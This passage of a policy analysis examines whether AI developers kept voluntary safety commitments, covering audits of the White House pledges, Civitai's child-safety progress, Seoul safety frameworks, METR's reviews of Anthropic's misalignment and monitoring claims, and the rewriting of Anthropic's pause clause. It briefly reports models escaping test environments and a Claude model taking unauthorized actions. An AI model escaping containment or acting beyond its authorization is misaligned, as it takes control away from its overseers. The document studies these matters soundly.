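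The theory also assumes that companies improve enough to satisfy their critics. Platforms mostly didn't, and their failures gave campaigners evidence. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which had documented sexual deepfakes on Discord in 2023, lobbied for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and attended its signing. NCOSE says in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that it also briefed the FTC before the platforms' deadline. Qiwei and colleagues used their audit of X to argue for federal legislation seven or eight months before Trump signed the Act, although there is no sign that Congress relied on the audit.

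The bans may also have reduced companies' opposition to the Act. Companies that had accepted reports of nonconsensual imagery for years already had the forms and staff, so the Act required less of them. They would also have found it awkward to argue that removing such images was wrong or impossible. On balance, the written promises probably did more to make a removal law acceptable than to prevent one, and the companies' failure to keep them made it easier to argue that a law was needed. This judgement rests on a single case, and nobody can know what legislators would have done if Reddit and the others had never banned deepfakes.

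For tools, the voluntary bans came too late to cause much delay. Civitai prohibited models of real people in May 2025, the same month Trump signed the removal law. The EU's ban on nudifiers took effect about eighteen months later.

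## Have AI developers done what they promised?

At the end of 2024, the companies that had signed the White House AI commitments could point to public evidence for about half of what they had promised. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether they did the other half. Anyone could check Pornhub's ban with a simple search, but outsiders can learn which tests a developer ran before a release, or who can copy its models, only if the developer tells them.

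### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check, covering all 16 signatories. The eight commitments were worded too loosely to mark as kept or broken, so they wrote 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage of the original text. A company scored 1 on a question if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count.

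Two researchers independently assigned each of the 480 scores. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. About half of the final scores were 1, so two people guessing would have agreed about half the time. Compared with that, 76% is only moderate agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

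| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing models by trying to misuse them | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

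A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. The study gives two different average scores for the commitment to protect weights, only because the data company Palantir has a zero in the study's text and full marks in its detailed scores. On either average, this commitment had the least evidence behind it.

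All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which any seller would do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The scoring method exaggerates companies' apparent tendency to keep the promises that help them sell, because public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments that requires publication. Keeping that commitment necessarily left evidence, whereas a company could have guarded its model weights well without saying anything about it.

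Early signatories scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Apple signed a year later and had only about five months before the cut-off, which may explain part of its low score. The first two groups both had more than 15 months, so lack of time does not explain the gap between them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already working in ways that fit the commitments.

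The scores track membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with AI safety, more closely than the date of signing. The Forum's six members, which all signed in July 2023, had the six highest scores, each at least 67%. Inflection, the only other company to sign that July, was not a member and scored 37%, below the average of the September group. Membership could itself earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but that would account for only a fifth of the gap between members and non-members. The members also include some of the world's largest technology companies, which can afford more safety staff and more people to write about their work.

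### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. It does not mean that the company broke its promise.

Anthropic scored 0 for restricting access to model weights, though it may well have restricted access in 2024 without explicitly saying so. The White House commitments included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The researchers turned this into a yes-or-no question and searched Anthropic's publications for an answer. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that it used them to restrict access to weights. It scored 1 for its other measures to secure weights and 1 for its programme against insider threats, which gave it 67% for the whole commitment.

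Some scores of zero are better evidence of inaction than others. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to pay outsiders to report flaws. Such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it, and companies have little reason to keep one secret.

The method can also give companies too much credit. Anthropic received all four points for marking AI-made audio and images because it made no models that produced them. Without those four indicators, its total falls from 80% to 77%. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation. Companies also received points for work they would have done anyway, so the average of 53% does not measure how much the White House changed their behaviour.

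We also cannot use the scores to calculate how long the commitments were enforced, as we did for the content bans, because a missing document does not provide a date on which a commitment lapsed.

Companies could make such checks easier. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that lists what it has done about each of its commitments. Other companies only declared success. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met its promise to share information about risks, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public releases.

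### The 2024 promises on sexual images

Two sets of promises from 2024 are closest in subject to the content bans. In September the White House announced one set, on image-based sexual abuse, which includes nonconsensual intimate imagery of adults and sexual images of children. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to keep such material out of their training data and to test whether their models could produce it. Common Crawl, which supplies data collected from the web, made only the promise about data.

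The five developers also promised to remove nude images from training data, but only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". A company that removed none could say removal had not been appropriate. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told the news site The 19th that she was curious how the companies would do it, because a crude filter would also discard images of scientific or artistic value. She compared voluntary commitments to letting companies write the exam that others grade them on.

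Nicole Gill, who runs the campaign group Accountable Tech, pointed out that the commitments had no enforcement mechanism and that few people had the resources to follow up on them. No one seems to have systematically reviewed the signatories since. The announcement also mixed new promises with earlier work. Meta, for example, cited a partnership from 2021.

X was not on the White House list, but it signed separate principles against image-based sexual abuse, which three advocacy groups published the same day. Less than sixteen months later, Grok posted large numbers of sexualised pictures on X.

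The other set of promises, called Safety by Design, dates from April 2024 and concerns child safety. Thorn drew it up with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on technology's effects on society. Eleven companies have signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Civitai. Sexual images of children are already illegal, but the companies promised precautions that go well beyond deleting them, such as testing a model before hosting it.

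The signatories also agreed to report on their progress, so there is more evidence about these commitments than about the White House commitments on sexual images. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual report, covers the year to April 2025. Its account of Anthropic is relevant to both sets of promises. About seven months after its White House promise, Anthropic reported that it was still "in the process of adopting" measures to keep nonconsensual intimate imagery and child abuse images out of its training data. It had begun to apply a general filter for sexual content to images collected from the web. Anthropic's models did not produce images, so the incomplete safeguards mattered less than they would have at a company that sold an image generator.

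### Civitai's unfinished list

Civitai has the most detailed record because it agreed at the outset to publish an update every three months. It did so in July 2024, October 2024 and January 2025. Thorn then moved every company to annual reports. The October update reported no new progress, and Civitai said it had had other priorities, according to Thorn (2025).

The table follows six tasks that Civitai had still to do in July 2024.

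| Task | July 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the images its service generates | Not done | Done | Done |
| Label those images as AI-made | Not done | Not done | Done, but labels are easy to strip |
| Keep "nudifying" tools off the site | Not done | Rule adopted | Rule adopted, detection inconsistent |
| Check uploads against verified lists of known abuse images | Not done | Not done | Not done |
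| Test models before hosting them | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Add child-safety details to model pages | Not done | Not done | Not done |

After a year, Civitai had finished one of the six, partly done two and not completed the other three. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) had slightly different results in January because it graded all nine of Thorn's principles, including ones Civitai had met from the start. It found no gaps on two, some progress on three and no start on two. The other two did not apply because Civitai builds no models of its own.

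Civitai delayed partly because it lacked the computing hardware to test every upload, though it expected to launch a trial system later in 2025. It was also seeking a licence for Microsoft's image-matching software, which would let it use the verified lists. It said moderation tools had taken about a quarter of its development time. Testing models before hosting them was still the most important item for a model-hosting site, because people can keep using copies they downloaded before a model was removed.

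By April 2025, Civitai reported having deleted 258 models built to produce sexual images of children, blocked 380 attempts to upload such models and banned almost 22,000 accounts for various violations. Thorn states that it did not verify or audit these figures. In October 2024, Civitai had reported blocking more than 400 such uploads, yet six months later it gave its total since joining as 380. It may have changed what it counted, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

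Outside evidence also suggests that Civitai enforced its new rule on nudifying tools weakly at first. Civitai had adopted the rule by January 2025 and reported removing 19 nudifying services by April. In January, however, the popular adapter that advertised nudifying in its name was still on the site, although the name alone should have been enough to find it. The rule was then at most a few months old, so Civitai may have removed the adapter soon afterwards.

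Civitai looks worse than most signatories partly because it let Thorn publish what it had not done. Thorn listed unmet commitments only for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. Metaphysic had carried out only two trial runs of the testing it had promised, and Mistral had not begun screening the output of its hosted models. For the other companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, Thorn relayed their own descriptions or linked to their reports without saying where they fell short. The lack of listed gaps therefore doesn't show that the large developers met all their commitments.

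Thorn is also not wholly independent, because it designed the programme and supplies detection software to at least one company it reports on, OpenAI. Even so, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a short summary with the same title as the annual report, concluded that model-hosting sites and search engines were not consistently checking uploads or removing abusive tools from results. It also called for third-party assessments, because a company's own staff can miss things.

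### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise is unusually easy to check, since anyone can see whether a framework has been published. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 20 signatories, including some added as late as the week of the deadline.

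Eight of the 20 companies had still published nothing in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. Missing the deadline is a clearer failure than a zero in the White House study, because the companies had promised to publish. No one had set a penalty, so the eight companies lost little by missing it.

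The other 12 published safety frameworks, but often in terms that would be hard to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard was demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

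These grades measure what each framework commits its developer to, so a careful company whose framework promises little would score badly. The White House scores measure evidence of action, so the two sets of scores, including OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34%, are not comparable.

The weaknesses behind the low grades make it harder to check whether companies have kept their promises. In Seoul the companies had promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. An outsider needs to know the threshold to tell whether a company has broken that promise. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also left the company discretion over whether to pause, with phrases such as "may consider".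 Seven of the 12 scored zero on the use of internal auditors.

California law now backs some of these promises. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks but also to keep them vague.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has taken the closest outside look at a developer's safety claims. It reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assessed the risk of catastrophe from the company's models. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to do much harm, and that severe, pervasive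 misalignment it had not noticed was very unlikely.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

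This is a mixed verdict on the company with the highest-graded framework. Anthropic had assessed the risk, published the result and let critics see more than the public could. Its conclusion seemed right for the models of July 2026. However, because that conclusion relied on the models' limited capabilities, Anthropic has to reassess the risk for each stronger model, and METR doubted that its methods would be good enough for that.

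Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after receiving its comments.

METR had more access for its next piece of work, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. It added that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. A developer's precautions depend on such thresholds, so it matters a great deal who decides whether a model has crossed one.

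METR comes closer than anyone else in this field to the "informed outsiders" whom King and Lenox thought self-regulation needed, but it cannot penalise a developer, and the developer controls what METR may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern in a competitive industry. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but other researchers cannot check them against the redacted evidence.

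## Which safety commitments have AI developers withdrawn or rewritten?

Anthropic repealed its pause clause after about 29 months, before METR reviewed the company's risk assessment in the autumn of 2026. Google and OpenAI have also dropped or loosened public commitments. Anthropic has kept some of its other commitments and tightened a few.

### The pause clause of September 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first such framework from any AI developer, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

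In the policy, Anthropic grouped the safeguards it required at each threshold of dangerous capability into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When it replaced the policy, Anthropic explained that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about later models (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes this pause clause from an old online exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for suggesting that the conditions for a pause were unclear.

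The 2023 policy had one exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", in which a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

On 15 October 2024, in version 2.0, Anthropic made the exception much wider. It could now lower its safeguards, even without an emergency, if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Widening the exception counts as narrowing the commitment, so the pause clause's written duration is strictly just under 13 months. The 29-month figure runs to the day Anthropic removed the clause altogether.

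Version 2.0 also doubled the interval between rounds of safety testing, from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and argued that the short interval had led to rushed, poorer tests. The argument is reasonable, and few companies publish a list of their own lapses, but Anthropic still responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

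Another promise ended on 31 March 2025, after about 18 months, with version 2.1 of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic had said that by the time it built models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. It said it dropped this promise because dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels. Within two months it was applying ASL-3 safeguards to some models, when the old promise would have required finished tests for ASL-4. Anthropic did keep planning for later models, and the same revision added some thresholds beyond ASL-3, including one for helping state weapons programmes.

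On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of stealing one added little to the risk.

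None of these revisions removed the central promise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled that staff could already read early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025. So for about the last year of the promise, Anthropic was repeating it publicly while some of its staff were thinking of replacing it.

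### What replaced the pause clause

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The plans and recommendations differ most for the most capable models.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
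|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that misuse or theft won't significantly raise the risk |
| Help expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage important work that people rely on it to do | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong case that it will not do so |
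| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Complete listed security, monitoring and testing projects | Make a strong case covering state-backed users, insiders and the model itself |

For the second and fourth rows, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security close to level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against states trying to steal a model's weights. Under its old policy, Anthropic had promised to meet a standard of this kind. It did not lower any existing protection, so the rewrite weakened only what it had promised to do later.

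Anthropic has added measures that partly make up for the lost promise. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. It also produces a Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In the report, Anthropic must say how large the remaining risk is and why it thinks the benefits justify it. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

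The third addition is external review, which Anthropic must obtain only when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In version 3.0, a model was "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that test. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish anything that isn't confidential. METR had less freedom in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review of the misalignment section.

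An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the pause clause and commits Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not a delay.

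Anthropic has kept the duty to pause in two situations, when it is well ahead and when its rivals are careful too. These are the situations in which a pause would set it back least. Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is what Anthropic says it expects. To tell whether either situation applies, the company would need to know a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models, and it concedes that it will often have too little information.

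Anthropic also raised one of its thresholds. The old policy required Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had dealt with misalignment risks if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold, but said it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with the much higher one of compressing two years of progress into one. The new policy still recommends that the industry make a strong case for safety at the new threshold, but Anthropic no longer promises to do so itself.

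### Four revisions in under five months

Anthropic then revised version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026. The first revision, on 2 April, partly addressed criticism about pausing. In the appendix, Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations not listed there. Anthropic described this as a clarification, saying it had always been free to pause.

On 29 April, Anthropic tightened its policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. Until then, management had chosen the reviewers after consulting the board and the trust. On 26 May, the company revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

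Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July, strengthened one commitment and weakened another. It requires the company to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But in February Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and after about four and a half months it replaced that with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees. The company said some material had become too sensitive to share so widely as it grew.

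Anthropic also changed how it would judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research. Under the July wording, if AI tools only kept progress from slowing below its old rate, the threshold would not be crossed, however much of the work the tools were doing. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady rate of progress might stay steady. The change also makes the threshold harder to reach, and reaching it is one of the two conditions for a compulsory external review.

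### The dispute over the repeal

Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause can make the world less safe. It says that if it paused development to build safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

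Anthropic gave two other reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, especially in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such trials finished. The second was that one company might not be able to implement some of the later safeguards alone. RAND's highest security level is "currently not possible", according to the RAND report that Anthropic cites, and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

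Roger Dearnaley puts rough numbers on the main argument in a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60% if a rival does. Anthropic would then lower the chance to 60% by stopping alone.

That sum leaves out the effect a pause might have on the other companies. Suppose that there is a probability q that rivals would follow Anthropic's example, and that a shared pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Pausing is then the better choice if

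0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

which requires q to be more than about 57%. Someone who thinks a public pause by a leading company would alarm governments into acting might accept a figure that high. Anthropic evidently does not. The 80% and 60% are also guesses, and a company already in the race has an obvious interest in believing that it would do better than its rivals.

The critics' main complaint, though, is that Anthropic broke its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Anthropic and its staff also used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. On this view, a promise to pause matters only when rivals are pressing ahead, because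 at other times a company loses little by pausing. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent".

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanks the company for saying openly that it would not keep to the policy. Thomas concedes that Anthropic's text and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far firmer than they proved to be, and says this reflected "pretty poor judgement". A company's later promises may deserve less trust even if it had good reasons to withdraw an earlier one.

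The critics' strongest argument concerns the exceptions. Version 2.0 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a careless rival reached a danger threshold first. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first itself. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It had met the ASL-3 requirements alone and at what it called reasonable cost. It therefore repealed the pause clause before competition had made the clause too expensive, because it expected that to happen.

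Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but grew more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the clause and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added, and the old thresholds already gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. They prefer dropping the clause and explaining why, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they worry that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable danger would cause much less alarm than a halt to training, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how this could become a feedback loop, in which looser commitments speed up development and so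 encourage companies to loosen them further.

They also thought Anthropic's argument meant it had to campaign harder for regulation, since only regulation could also bind its rivals. The company has since moved toward doing so.

### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down later in 2026, after a summer in which models from several developers escaped from test environments. By September it had paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. They could return to their old jobs only once their teams had met set security criteria. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI was also slowing some releases, but neither company was stopping. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to improve its models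 more slowly.

Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if its progress by January was not good enough.

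Separately, Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. He gave no end date for this second pause. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

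Anthropic took these November measures nine months after deleting its promise to pause. That promise, by contrast, is not known to have stopped any training run, although Anthropic says the policy led it to build safeguards sooner. But the November measures were decisions about particular models, and Anthropic can end them at any time. Amodei still called a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

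Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favours a much longer pause, disagreed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimated effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate comes from a speculative model, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

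The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

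Investors did not seem to regard the announcement as costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially so soon after the company went public. One LessWrong reader suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either account.

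In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. A six-week pause only partly tests his prediction that it wouldn't. Another postponement in January, while rivals kept training, would be a better test.

The delay also followed a public attack on the company. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Some signatories run other AI companies, so they are not disinterested.

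The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That is unfair as a description of February, when the company published the new policy with a long explanation. It better describes the wider exception of October 2024, since many people evidently still believed afterward that the pause clause was binding. Whether the statement influenced the delay is unknown. Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, and Anthropic had already begun to move staff.

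### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's two changes

Google's pledge on weapons lasted six years and eight months, much longer than Anthropic's pause clause. In its AI Principles of 7 June 2018, Google listed uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Its employees had been protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles that dropped the list and instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead.

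OpenAI narrowed its rule on military customers sooner, after at least nine months. By March 2023 its usage policies prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January 2024 it removed the second phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It said that it wanted clearer rules, and that some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, was compatible with its mission.

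Both companies had given up a whole class of customers, much as Twitter did with political advertisers. By July 2026, the physicist and industry critic Max Tegmark was pointing to efforts by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to work with the military, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

OpenAI's second change concerned its rivals. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, barred the company from releasing models above a set level of risk, whatever competitors did. In the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of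 severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

The clause resembles the exception Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, though Anthropic had also promised to lobby for regulation. OpenAI's conditions are stricter in one respect, because they require it to keep better safeguards than the company it is responding to, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

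| Commitment | Adopted | Changed | Written duration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons | 7 June 2018 | 4 Feb 2025 | 6 yr 8 mo | Repealed |
| OpenAI: no military use | By March 2023 | 10 Jan 2024 | At least 9 mo | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | 19 Sept 2023 | 15 Oct 2024 | 13 mo | Narrowed (repealed at 29 mo) |
| Anthropic: define the next level's tests early | 19 Sept 2023 | 31 March 2025 | 18 mo | Repealed |
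| OpenAI: release limits regardless of rivals | 18 Dec 2023 | 15 April 2025 | 16 mo | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: full risk reports for all cleared staff | 24 Feb 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 4½ mo | Narrowed |

The companies cited competition among their reasons for three of the six changes: Google's, Anthropic's repeal of its pause clause, and OpenAI's exception for rivals. An average of these durations would be misleading, as it would for the ended content bans. Anthropic accounts for half the rows partly because it keeps old versions of its commitments online with a list of changes, which makes its retreats easier to find than those of a company that publishes less.

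### Commitments that companies kept or tightened

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, says that as far as he can recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive later have almost always backed out "as soon as the bill comes due". The best counterexample is Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which it promised in September 2023 and put into effect about 20 months later, in May 2025, for the models that needed them. They included software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. Yudkowsky could reply that the safeguards weren't very expensive, since Anthropic itself called the cost reasonable and had relaxed the security requirement on insiders in the same month.

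Anthropic has kept some smaller promises too. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April it had met two of its roadmap goals. One was to launch several ambitious security projects, which is much easier than completing them. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. In September Amodei committed the company to bringing in outside evaluators and giving them access similar to an employee's. By the end of November it had brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

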